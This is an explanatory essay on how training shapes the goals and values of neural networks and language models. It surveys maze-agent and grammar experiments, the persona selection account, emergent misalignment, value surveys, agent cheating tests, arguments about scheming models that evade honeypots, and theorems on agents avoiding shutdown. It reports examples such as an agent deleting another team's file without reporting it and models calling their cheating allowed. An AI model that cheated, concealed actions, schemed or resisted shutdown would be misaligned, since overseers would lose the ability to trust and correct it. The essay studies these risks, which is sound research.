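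To test this explanation, the researchers removed the patterned backgrounds and trained 100 new agents. Many of these agents had no strong preference between a red line and a green line, and the rest split about evenly. Agents' choices in this test accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to a red line, so the explanation is good but incomplete. The researchers think the original agents were more consistent because the backgrounds made the red channel more useful.

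"Yellow things" and "lines" were therefore the wrong candidate goals to compare, and a better list would have included "whatever is bright in the red channel", which few people would have thought of. On a plain background, agents were about equally likely to learn a goal based on the red channel or the green channel, yet a test with a red line and a yellow gem could make this look like a strong bias towards colour. How concentrated the learned goals seem can depend on which features researchers choose to set against each other.

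It also helps explain why the two teams disagreed about shape and colour. They used different networks, images and objects, so neither result is a general law about what agents prefer.

The researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line and gave each of them 11 tests. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Anyone looking for oddities among so many agents and measurements is bound to find some, so this is not good evidence about how common harmful outliers are. But it does show that a small number of runs can miss rare behaviour. If one seed in 500 produces a certain behaviour, three runs have a 0.6% chance of including it, 100 runs have an 18% chance, and about 1,500 runs are needed for a 95% chance. The effective number of outcomes would be about 1.01, compared with 1 if the behaviour never occurred.

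### Learned rules that form clusters

When different seeds produce different results, those results could be spread along a continuum or gathered around a few rules. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, or had neither property. A network could therefore learn to count the brackets or to check the nesting. The researchers tested the networks on strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested.

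All the networks were at least 99% accurate on strings like those in training. On the new strings, most fell into two distinct groups, one for each rule. A small third group classified the new strings only by their first bracket. That rule would fail on many of the training strings, so these networks must have suppressed it on familiar strings and relied on it for unfamiliar ones. The researchers suspect the rule was left over from an early stage of training.

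Chance, the number of layers and weight decay all influenced which rule a network learned. Single-layer networks never learned the nesting rule, while those with two or three layers could learn either. Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks the weights throughout training, favoured nesting in two-layer networks but counting in three-layer ones. If weight decay favours simpler solutions, which rule is simpler depends on the network.

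Before the rules conflicted, the researchers could also partly predict which one a network would follow. Networks with certain patterns of attention (the mechanism by which a transformer weighs different parts of its input) on ordinary strings usually applied the nesting rule to the new ones. But disabling some of these patterns made the networks follow the nesting rule more often, so a pattern can help predict a rule without helping to carry it out.

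Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, found similar clusters in the grammar rules that networks learn, and showed how the training data affect the odds of learning each rule. Their networks learned to turn statements into questions. In training, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the same answer as moving the main one. The two rules give different answers for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Moving the main auxiliary gives the correct question, which begins with "Does", while the simpler rule of moving the first auxiliary gives one that begins with "Doesn't".

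The networks also practised copying statements, which the researchers varied. When none of the statements had a clause in the middle, like "who doesn't sing", none of the 50 seeds produced a network that learned the correct rule for questions. When all of them had one, most seeds did. With a mixture, the outcome depended much more on the seed. The copied statements never showed how to form a question, so data from one task helped determine the rule learned for another.

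Among runs that settled, the final accuracy on conflicting sentences was either about 100% or about 0%, whatever the mixture. In other runs, this accuracy kept swinging during training, even though the networks were always right on familiar sentences. The two clusters are clear only if we leave these runs out. When the copied sentences had fewer than five grammatical structures, networks memorised them without learning a general rule. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, networks reliably settled on a rule.

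Averages are misleading when results form clusters. If 30 of 50 runs learn a rule that scores 100% and 20 learn one that scores 0%, the average accuracy is 60%, which no run scored. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found such clusters among networks tested on adding numbers longer than those in training. Runs tended either to succeed or to fail, and the average improved fairly smoothly as networks grew because more runs succeeded. The most common result jumped abruptly at a certain size. Someone who trained one network of each size would probably see the jump and might think the ability had appeared suddenly, when the probability of learning it had been rising gradually.

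In these grammar and bracket tasks, networks mostly learn one of a few rules, but chance can still decide which one. If 45 of 50 seeds learned one rule and five learned the other, the effective number of outcomes would be 1.38, compared with 2 for an even split. But the researchers designed the tasks around two simple rules, so it is unsurprising that most networks learned one or the other. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents had to choose between channels of an image, a choice nobody had designed, and many of them ended up somewhere in between.

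## Values in language models: fine-tuning experiments and surveys

The networks in the maze and grammar experiments started with random weights, so what they learned depended almost entirely on the task and their own biases. A chatbot such as Claude or ChatGPT enters the later stages of its training with detailed knowledge of how people think, talk and behave. That knowledge could make some values much easier to learn than others.

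### Picking a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by Anthropic, the company behind Claude, develops this idea into a general account of AI assistants. Language models first learn to predict how documents continue, a stage called pre-training. Suppose a story has David wondering whether to recommend a colleague for a job that he secretly wants himself. To predict what comes next, a model needs some representation of David's aims and character. A model that learns from enough text can therefore simulate a vast range of characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and AIs.

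In post-training, developers give the model conversations between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust its weights to make the Assistant's replies more like the ones they want. According to Marks and colleagues, this mostly selects and refines one of the characters that the model can already simulate. If so, the Assistant's values would be those of a character drawn from human writing, and the characters that this writing makes more likely would be drawn more often.

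In this account, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. The strictest version treats fine-tuning (further training of an existing model, usually on a small set of examples) as an application of Bayes' rule. Each character's probability is multiplied by the chance that this character would have given the reply in the example, and the results are then rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a model learns from examples in which the Assistant slips security flaws into code that a user asked for. With three candidate characters and invented numbers, the calculation would go like this:

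| Character | Probability at first | Chance of writing insecure code unasked | After 1 example | After 3 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | 98.9% | 1% | 77.9% | 0.2% |
| Careless | 1% | 20% | 15.8% | 13.5% |
| Malicious | 0.1% | 80% | 6.3% | 86.3% |

Three examples are enough to make the malicious character the most likely, although it started with a probability of one in a thousand. If the users had asked for insecure code, all three characters might have been equally willing to write it, in which case the probabilities would not have changed.

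Characters that fit the training examples equally well keep the relative odds they started with, as with "go right" and "get the coin". A sincere helper and an impostor who always imitates one would give the same replies in training, so their relative odds would come from pre-training.

### Signs of the source text

Several odd results make sense if models draw on characters from their training text. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then gave the number of US states as 38, as if it were in the 19th century. Researchers trained another model on repeated statements that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German. When they told the model to be Pangolin, it replied in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

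In an example from Marks and colleagues, researchers began a reply on behalf of Claude Opus 4 with an unfinished sentence about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". If the model had drawn a goal evenly from everything an AI might want, paperclips would have been no more likely than staples. But paperclips are the standard example in writing about dangerous AI, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training rewarded this goal. The test shows that the model's idea of a plausible secret goal came from human text, but not that the model wanted to make paperclips, since the researchers had already written that it had a secret goal.

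If the training text affects which values a model is likely to learn, changing the text should change which values are likely. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Tice and others in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AIs to the pre-training data made the final assistant behave better, and adding descriptions of malicious AIs made it behave worse.

Researchers can identify features, patterns in a network's internal activity that correspond to particular concepts. Wang and others found a feature in GPT-4o that became more active after harmful fine-tuning. It also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and turning it up or down made the model's misbehaviour stronger or weaker.

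### How complete the account is

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains. The underlying model could have aims of its own and merely play the Assistant, or it could be a neutral simulator, with all the goals belonging to the characters. They also discuss several possibilities between these extremes.

One reason to doubt the account is that networks can learn to pursue goals without human text. Programs that started from random weights, with no characters to draw on, reached superhuman strength at chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone. As developers do more reinforcement learning in post-training, language models may also learn goals that belong to no character. Marks and colleagues had not noticed the account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they call this an intuitive impression and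 think the account could become much less useful in future.

A system might deceive users without simulating a deceptive character. In one thought experiment, a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate a dishonest Alice, or it could simulate an honest Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob really does not know the answer, so an investigator who checked whether each character was honest would find nothing wrong.

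Post-training also appears to create some new features. In one study, these made up under 1% of the features in a post-trained model, but Marks and colleagues warn that features inherited from pre-training may be easier to interpret, in which case researchers would tend to miss the new ones.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a message in which a user was about to flip a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant a simple probability problem, which the model tends to prefer, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. The model had to continue the user's message rather than reply as the Assistant. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many such pairs, the version without post-training usually gave each result a probability of about 50%. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text that was not in the Assistant's voice.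 This could be because the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes or because the model itself has acquired preferences, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two.

### When narrow training spreads

The most studied test of these ideas is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on harmful behaviour in one narrow area makes it misbehave in many others. Betley and others discovered it when models they had trained to write insecure code also expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. These behaviours have little in common, except that a person who secretly sabotages code is more likely than most to wish people harm.

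The persona account explains the spread of misbehaviour as a change in the model's estimate of who the Assistant is. The account has supporters outside Anthropic. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophical paper about which parts of a language model might count as minds, describes such training as pushing models into a broadly coherent "evil" persona. The account also explains why the misbehaviour does not spread when the users in the training examples ask for insecure code, since writing the same code on request is not a sign of malice.

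Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think this explanation relies too much on comparing models with people. They tried to predict where misbehaviour would appear before any harmful training. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations, in 12 combinations of model and data. They then gave the fine-tuned models 822 prompts that people had sent to chatbots, and had another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for how evil it was.

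Their prediction used activations, the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes text. They took the activations for all the training prompts, as they were before fine-tuning, and found their average. The distance of a test prompt from this average was

distance = 1 − cosine similarity

where cosine similarity is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The closer a test prompt was to the training data, the more evil the answers tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that answers always became less evil as distance grew. Before the harmful training it was only −0.07, so the nearby prompts were not simply ones that invite bad answers.

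This is strong evidence that the spread follows a pattern, but −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any one prompt. Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts with similar distances, which smooths out differences between prompts, and chose the layer of each network where the correlation was strongest. For the three sets of bad advice, though not for insecure code, open-ended prompts also tended to be closer to the training data, so part of the effect could come from the freedom that such prompts allow. Adding a random token or two to the end of a prompt could also make its answers much more or less evil in ways that distance did not predict.

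### One bad character or many directions

If every harmful data set brought out the same evil character, the resulting changes inside a model should look alike. Soligo and others had earlier found that they did. For each data set, they calculated the direction in the model's activations along which misaligned answers differ from normal ones. The directions from different data sets had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

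Li and colleagues found that the similarity between the directions a model learns from two data sets depends on the data sets. In one model, the directions for bad medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. The model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the medical advice direction from that model cut the rate to 1.3%, while removing the insecure code direction raised it to 15.3%.

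The format of the data mattered as well as the content. When the researchers rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. A simple explanation based on character would not predict this, since someone who gives dangerous medical advice is equally malicious in either format.

They also compared fine-tuned models with models they had only instructed to be evil. Across four models, the correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code but only −0.08 with the instruction. They conclude that fine-tuning does not produce a general evil persona. However, the contrast is clear in some models but not in all. With the instruction, the correlation was +0.69 in one model and −0.66 in another, and in the second model fine-tuning gave almost the same figure.

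A defender of the persona account could reply that characters can behave differently in different situations. After training on bad medical advice, a model might assign some probability to a malicious Assistant and some to one who is only wrong about medicine, and prompts about health would bring out both. This reply would fit the results on distance, but it makes the account harder to test, because almost any pattern of misbehaviour fits some character. Measuring distance, by contrast, gives a definite prediction in advance.

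Both sides hold that what a model has already learned strongly affects how the effects of narrow training spread, so neither supports the view that values are picked almost uniformly at random. They disagree about whether most harmful training leads to one outcome or whether each kind of data leads to its own. If Li and colleagues are right, someone could predict the outcome from the data, but could predict much less from knowing only that the data are harmful.

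Another possibility is that broad misalignment is easier for a network to learn. Li and colleagues describe a 2026 paper by Soligo and others as arguing that it is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for narrower solutions by training a model on risky financial advice while varying the size of the training steps in different patterns. None produced a model that fitted the advice equally well and was meaningfully better behaved elsewhere. This is consistent with broad misalignment being the easy solution, but they tried only a few patterns on one model and one dataset.

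The same study also trained models on real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Training on the most unpopular answers caused broad misalignment, as expected, but training on the most popular ones also caused some. The persona account has trouble explaining the second result, because popular answers give little sign of a malicious character. The researchers point out that fine-tuning can also make a model forget part of its earlier safety training, so some of what looks like a new character may be the result of that forgetting.

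### Training one value at a time

In most of this research, people train models to misbehave. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, studied what else changes when developers teach a model something good. They listed 66 values, based on the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. They had enough data for 49 of them, and trained four models on one value at a time. They used two training methods. The first used pairs of answers, one of which expressed the value better than the other, and the second used examples of good answers for the model to imitate.

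They then tested each model on all 66 values, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values called for different actions. If a is the share of cases in which the original model acted on a value and a′ is the share after training, the effect of the training is

(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ is at least a, and (a′ − a) / a otherwise.

Suppose a model acts on honesty in 60% of cases before it is trained on kindness. If the training raises this to 80%, the effect is 0.5, because the rate has risen halfway from 60% to 100%. If the training lowers it to 30%, the effect is −0.5, because the rate has fallen halfway to zero.

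The similarity of two values' descriptions barely predicted how training on one would affect the other, with a correlation of only 0.05. The best predictor compared a model's activations during answers that expressed a value with its activations during answers that opposed it. Values for which these differences were similar tended to affect each other in training, with a correlation of about 0.45. Any similarity measure could have reached at most about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, whereas training on kindness might affect honesty more than training on honesty affects kindness.

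Values in these models are therefore partly linked, and training produces some combinations more readily than others. Similarly, in the maze experiments, training on one object changed an agent's preferences among objects it had never been trained to reach. But a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranking of effects, so most of what happens to the other values is still hard to predict.

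Some sets of values are also more stable than others. The researchers trained versions of one of the models on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted a reply that violated those values into each version's conversations. Versions whose six values had similar activations were more likely to return to them afterwards, with a correlation of 0.43.

The bundles were much the same in different models. Liu and colleagues calculated how similar every pair of values was in each model, and found that these similarities had an average correlation of 0.84 between models. The models came from two developers and ranged from 7 billion to 32 billion weights. A given kind of training may therefore push different models in similar directions, although models that relate values to each other in the same way can still hold different values.

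### What models write when they choose for themselves

Another approach is to let models describe the values they would like to have. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, wrote a draft, tested it in conversations, and then either adopted it or declared itself finished. Stroganov told the models to become better or happier in some runs and gave them no aim in others. Each model did three runs with each instruction, for a total of 54 runs.

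Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in most runs of every model. No run produced a prompt that presented deception, manipulation or power as a value. The models agreed less about other values. Acknowledging uncertainty was common in the prompts written by the two Claude models and GPT-5.1, but appeared in only one of nine runs for each of the other models.

Stroganov measured the agreement between two final prompts as the number of value words in both divided by the number in either. If one prompt mentions honesty, clarity and curiosity and another mentions honesty, clarity and safety, they share two values out of four, so their agreement is 0.5. The average agreement was 0.59 between runs of the same model and 0.48 between runs of different models.

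The difference is too large to be chance, so each model has tendencies of its own. But two prompts written by different models still had about four fifths as much in common as two written by the same model. Chance also mattered within a model, since repeated runs with the same instruction did not overlap completely. Part of the variation within a model comes from the different instructions, though. Words such as "helpful" might also appear in almost any prompt for an assistant.

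The study measured the content of the prompts rather than the models' behavior. In one run, GPT-4o revised its prompt 101 times, often reporting significant improvements. When Stroganov generated new answers using successive versions of GPT-4o's prompts, a judge could not reliably tell which version produced better answers in any of the 20 comparisons. A model can therefore keep rewriting its stated values with no detectable effect on its answers.

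### Surveys of many models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They gave each outcome an average score μ and a variance σ² to allow for inconsistent answers. The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

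where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve is below z. If the average scores differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the higher-scoring outcome about 84% of the time.

These scores predicted choices better for more capable models, and those models' scores were also more alike. Mazeika and colleagues call this similarity utility convergence and suggest that it comes from pre-training on overlapping data.

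Some of the convergence could come from less noise in the answers. If half the variation in each of two models' scores is random error, the scores will have a correlation of only 0.5 even if the underlying preferences are identical. More capable models answer more consistently, so their scores would become more alike even if their preferences did not.

The models also converged on some values that no one would have intended. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny this preference when asked directly.

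In a larger survey, *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 questions to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs and attitudes. They scored the models and the people on ten scales that psychologists use for basic values, such as security, tradition and stimulation. About half of the representative models they examined in detail gave answers that varied less than those of people in any country. They conclude that advanced models have a narrow core of values and do not reflect human diversity.

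The comparison needs care because it sets one model's repeated answers against the answers of many people. One person who answered the same survey thousands of times would also vary less than a country's population. We need to know how much models differ from each other to learn how widely training scatters values.

The results on that question are mixed. The researchers sorted people into five types and found the type closest to each model. Nine of the 12 models they list as closed-source were closest to a type that strongly values stimulation, power and independence and includes only 10.5% of people. The other three were closest to a type that values authority. The effective number of outcomes at order 1 was about 1.75 for these models, compared with 4.5 for people. But six of the nine models came from OpenAI, so the nine results are not independent. The ten open models that the researchers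 list, most of them small, were spread over three types, with an effective number of about 2.5.

The models also differed in how far they were from the average person, so models can all be unusual by human standards and still be far from one another. On the researchers' scale, ByteDance's Doubao was 0.536 from the human average and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.505, compared with an average distance of 0.527 between people.

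### Why agreement is hard to interpret

When mutation and development repeatedly produce the same form from unrelated genotypes, biologists can attribute the repetition to how genotypes map to forms. Agreement among language models is harder to attribute because developers train them on much of the same public text. It could come from a bias in how networks learn, from the text, or from both. The persona account predicts agreement because of the shared text. If that account is right, training currently favors a few values, but a change in the text could make it favor others.

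Models also learn from each other. The web now contains many conversations with earlier chatbots and many texts about them, and Marks and colleagues think this already influences how newer assistants behave. Some developers also train models on answers that other models wrote. If one popular assistant has a particular preference, its successors and competitors may acquire it. A survey of 106 models could then contain far fewer than 106 independent results, just as related entries in an RNA database did not evolve independently.

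Post-training is another reason models may share values. Most developers want an assistant that is honest, helpful and harmless, so it is unsurprising that models mention honesty. Stroganov used bare models to check whether the values were present from the start, but those models had already been through post-training. Zhang and colleagues found in their survey that post-training moved the values of the Qwen family of models almost directly towards the human average, but moved those of early Llama models in quite a different direction. The researchers attribute this difference to the training recipe rather than the network design.

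A cleaner experiment would vary one of these causes at a time. Researchers could train several models on the same text with different random seeds to measure the effect of chance, then train others on text with different values to see whether the models' values change with it. Tice and others did something similar to the second part by changing how often the pre-training data described good or bad AIs. Pre-training a large model is expensive, so nobody has repeated it with anywhere near the hundreds of seeds that researchers used for small maze agents.

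### Cheating on tasks

All these surveys rely mainly on models' answers, and tests of their behavior can show much larger differences. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Across 20 models and 25 scenarios, the share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

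*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the developer clearly matters, but it does not determine the result. One Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs.

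A model that cheats often may still value honesty. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models about their own attempts to cheat on cybersecurity tests, the models called their actions wrong less than half the time and often said they were allowed. AISI thinks some of these answers may reflect genuine misunderstanding. Instructions also affect how often models cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that strict warnings cut the average cheating rate in another set of cybersecurity tests from 33.0% to 8.5%.

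The spread also depends on which models and tasks researchers choose. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* lists rates between 9.1% and 14.1% for three OpenAI models and Claude Opus 4.7 in AISI's tests. AISI attributes much of the variation to training techniques and not just to capability, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Gray Swan's wider range covers models from developers whose techniques may differ more.

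The value surveys mostly tested older models than Gray Swan did, so the wide range in cheating does not prove that models with the same stated values act differently. But it is a reason not to infer similar behavior from similar survey answers. Two models can both rank honesty first and still differ on whether deleting another team's file without telling anyone is dishonest.

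## What each answer implies for the likelihood of misalignment

To turn a distribution over learned goals into a risk, we add up the probabilities of the goals we could not accept. If p(g) is the probability that training produces goal g, then

P(misalignment) = Σ p(g)

where the sum covers every unacceptable goal. Which goals are unacceptable depends partly on how much power the system will have. A strong wish to please people might be a minor fault in a chatbot and a serious one in a system that runs a government department.

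Suppose 1,000 goals fit the training record and only one is acceptable. If each goal is equally likely, the risk of misalignment is 99.9%. Now suppose training puts 90% of the probability on a single goal. If that goal is the acceptable one, the risk is 10%. If it is any other goal, the risk is at least 90%. When the remaining 10% is spread evenly over the other goals, the effective number of goals (at order 1) is about 2.8 in both cases, so knowing how concentrated the probability is doesn't show whether the risk is high or low.

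A strong bias does make other information more valuable. If we know that training strongly favours one of the 1,000 goals but have no idea which, the risk for a single run is 99.9%, the same as with a uniform draw. If evidence about the training process then makes the acceptable goal 1,000 times as likely to be the favourite as any particular alternative, the risk falls to about 55%. A uniform draw has no favourite, so this kind of evidence could not lower the risk.

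### What repeated runs can show

A laboratory could estimate how widely its results scatter by repeating a training run with new seeds. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, gives the chance that the next run will produce a goal that no earlier run produced:

chance of a new goal ≈ (number of goals seen exactly once) / (number of runs)

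If 20 runs produce 20 different goals, the estimated chance that the next run produces a new goal is 20/20. A new goal isn't certain, but it is very likely. If there were fewer than about 70 equally likely goals, 20 runs would have less than a 5% chance of all producing different goals. If 19 runs produce the same goal and one produces a different goal, the estimate is 1/20, or 5%.

That 5% is the chance of a surprise, not the chance of misalignment. If the common goal is unacceptable, the next run will probably be as bad as the others.

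If 20 runs all produced the same goal, the estimated probability of other goals would be zero, which is too confident. Even if that probability were 14%, all 20 runs would miss the other goals about 5% of the time. To lower this upper bound from 14% to 0.1%, the laboratory would need about 3,000 runs with the same result, which is impractical for a large language model.

The estimate also assumes that the next run draws from the same distribution, but AI companies usually make their next model larger and train it on different data. In the grammar experiments, changing the sentences that networks practised copying was enough to change which rule most networks learned.

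A more serious limit is that researchers can count only the differences their tests reveal. Twenty coin-game agents tested with the coin in its usual place would all seem to have the same goal. Schemers raise the same problem. Honeypots are staged situations where a model seems to have a real chance to misbehave. In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Evan Hubinger expects them to expose some early deceptive models but to stop working once models can recognise them.

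If 5% of training runs produce a schemer and a honeypot test exposes a schemer one time in five, there is about an 82% chance that 20 models from separate runs would all pass. Hubinger warns against simply retraining a model that fails. Retraining might make it honest, but he thinks it would more probably make the model warier about when to act.

### Failures that many developers share

Concentration also affects how correlated failures are across developers. If ten developers each have a 10% chance of producing a misaligned system, their results could be independent, or all ten could succeed or fail together.

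| Outcome | Independent results | Shared result |
|---|---|---|
| At least one system is misaligned | 65% | 10% |
| All ten systems are misaligned | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

The average number of misaligned systems is one in both columns. If a single misaligned system could cause a catastrophe, independent results are much more dangerous. If well-behaved systems could contain a misaligned one, the shared result is worse, because there might be no well-behaved systems left. Misaligned systems with the same goals would also have more reason to cooperate.

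Real developers' systems probably fall somewhere between the columns, because they use similar networks and overlapping training text. This could weaken safety methods that use one AI to check another, because a monitor with the same unwanted goal may not report what it sees. But a shared fault is easier to study, because once someone finds it in one system, every developer knows what to look for.

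### The simplicity argument for schemers

Besides counting goals, one can argue from simplicity that training will produce schemers. Carlsmith's report discusses the idea that a schemer's goal can be much simpler than the one its developers intended, because almost any long-term goal would give a model a reason to scheme.

Hubinger develops this argument by assuming that training is hard and varied enough that any successful model understands exactly what its developers want. He compares three kinds of model that could still earn full reward: an internally aligned model, which has the intended goal written into it; a corrigibly aligned model, which has a pointer directing it to find out what the developers want and do that; and a schemer.

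In one of Hubinger's two scenarios, every run converges on much the same simple solution. He compares a model with the intended goal, a model with a pointer to that goal, and a schemer with a simple long-term goal. All three need to understand the world and to plan, so he treats those parts as equally complex and compares only the goals. Suppose the intended goal takes 500 bits to describe, the pointer 60, and the simplest long-term goal 20. If each bit halves the probability, the schemer is 2^40, or about a trillion, times as likely as the model with the pointer. Making the intended goal more complicated would not add any bits to the schemer's goal.

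The result depends heavily on the assumption that the other parts of the two models take the same number of bits. If it took 50 extra bits to make a model plan over the long term and hide its aims, the model with the pointer would become about 1,000 times as likely as the schemer. The pointer might also need few bits. About 20 bits are enough to pick out one item from a list of a million, however complicated the item is. A model that already has a concept of what its developers want might need no more bits to point to that concept than to point to paperclips. Hubinger replies that the pointer is hard to get exactly right, because it could refer to the words of a particular person or the contents of a particular computer instead of what the developers meant.

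He accepts that honest models have one advantage, speed, because a schemer has to spend extra computation working out each time that behaving well will serve its goal. But he doubts that developers could exploit the difference without losing performance. In experiments with translation models, the smallest models that fitted the training data perfectly did worst on new text.

In his other scenario, the outcome depends on the path training takes, so similar runs can produce very different models. A model first picks up rough goals, such as going right, and then learns that it is in training. Making a rough goal long-term is a small change, and it would immediately give the model a reason to do whatever training rewards. After that, nothing in training would push the model to change that goal, whether it was to collect coins or stamps. Different runs could therefore fix different goals and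 still nearly all produce schemers.

Neither scenario requires a near-uniform draw. Hubinger's argument requires a draw concentrated on schemers as a kind, but his second scenario allows the probability to be spread widely over their particular goals. The risk adds up across those goals, so a thousand of them with a probability of 0.09% each would matter as much as one with 90%.

Belrose and Pope reply that "simple" is too vague to support the argument. If it means having a short description in a language that gives likely things short names, calling schemers simple only repeats the claim that they are likely. If it refers to the measured biases of neural networks, they think the evidence suggests that those biases make scheming less likely. Deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which may make it hard to implement the long chains of reasoning that scheming involves.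 Scheming would also require a model to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle sign that it could escape, whereas networks tend to learn functions that change gradually.

The point about shallow networks is weaker for models that write out their reasoning, because they can take many more steps than a single pass through the network allows. The preference for gradual change is well supported, but nobody has measured how strongly it counts against scheming in a large model.

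Belrose and Pope offer another parody. A network that overfits can give the same answer to every new problem, which is very simple, so a bias towards simplicity should favour overfitting. But such a network must also store the answers to all the training problems, which usually takes far more bits than a general rule. The parody does show that we have to count everything a model needs, including whatever it takes to scheme.

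Hubinger leaves open how strongly training might favor schemers over aligned models, and describes developers as some number of "bits underwater". If training makes a schemer about 1,000 times as likely as an aligned model, developers need about 10 bits of pressure toward alignment to close the gap, and he suggests that fairly simple methods might supply them. If the gap is 10,000 bits, they may have to change training fundamentally. Picking the best of 1,000 independent runs could supply about 10 bits, but only if developers had a test that schemers could not pass.

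### Why most reward functions favour staying switched on

Other arguments concern how agents would pursue their goals. Researchers have long suspected that staying switched on, gaining resources and keeping options open would help with almost any goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this for agents that choose the best possible actions for some reward function.

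For example, an agent can either shut down or carry on and settle permanently in one of three places. Each of these four final states has a different reward, and the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. There are 24 ways to assign the four rewards to the states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other 18, or 75%. With 999 places to settle instead of three, it would avoid shutdown in 99.9% of the assignments.

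The general proof uses the same kind of swap. If a reward function favours the option with fewer possibilities, exchanging some of its rewards produces a reward function that favours the option with more. In Pac-Man, for example, a move that leads straight to a ghost leaves only one final state, while other moves keep thousands open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's actual score.

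"Most" here refers to a count of rearranged reward functions, and the theorem gives no probability that any agent will have one of them. Turner and colleagues point this out, and add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which is a reason to expect some arrangements more than others. The theorem is true regardless of how training selects goals, but using it to predict that a trained agent will resist shutdown requires the rearrangements to be about equally likely.

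*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement that agents choose perfectly. It requires only that a decision procedure be retargetable, which roughly means that changing its settings can redirect it towards many different outcomes. The result therefore applies to more realistic agents, but it still counts how many settings lead to power-seeking and doesn't measure how likely training is to produce those settings.

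### Goals that fit the training record

Training does not pick a goal from all possible reward functions, so Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, considered only those for which the agent's behaviour in training was the best possible.

In their setting, the agent reaches a new situation where it can shut down or continue. Shutdown gives its reward once, but the agent can return to some other states and collect their rewards repeatedly. Suppose there are n such states and the agent cares enough about the future for repeat visits to count. A goal that makes shutdown best must give it a higher reward than any of these n states. Swapping shutdown's reward with that of any one of them produces a goal that makes the agent continue. None of the states appeared in training, so all n new goals fit the training record as well as the original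 did. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has n counterparts that don't, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals make the agent avoid shutdown. That is 90% for n = 9 and 99% for n = 99.

Krakovna and Kramar explicitly assume that the agent's goal is drawn uniformly at random from the goals that fit its training. They also assume that the agent learns a goal at all, that no reward is negative, and that the agent cannot return from the new situation to any state it visited in training.

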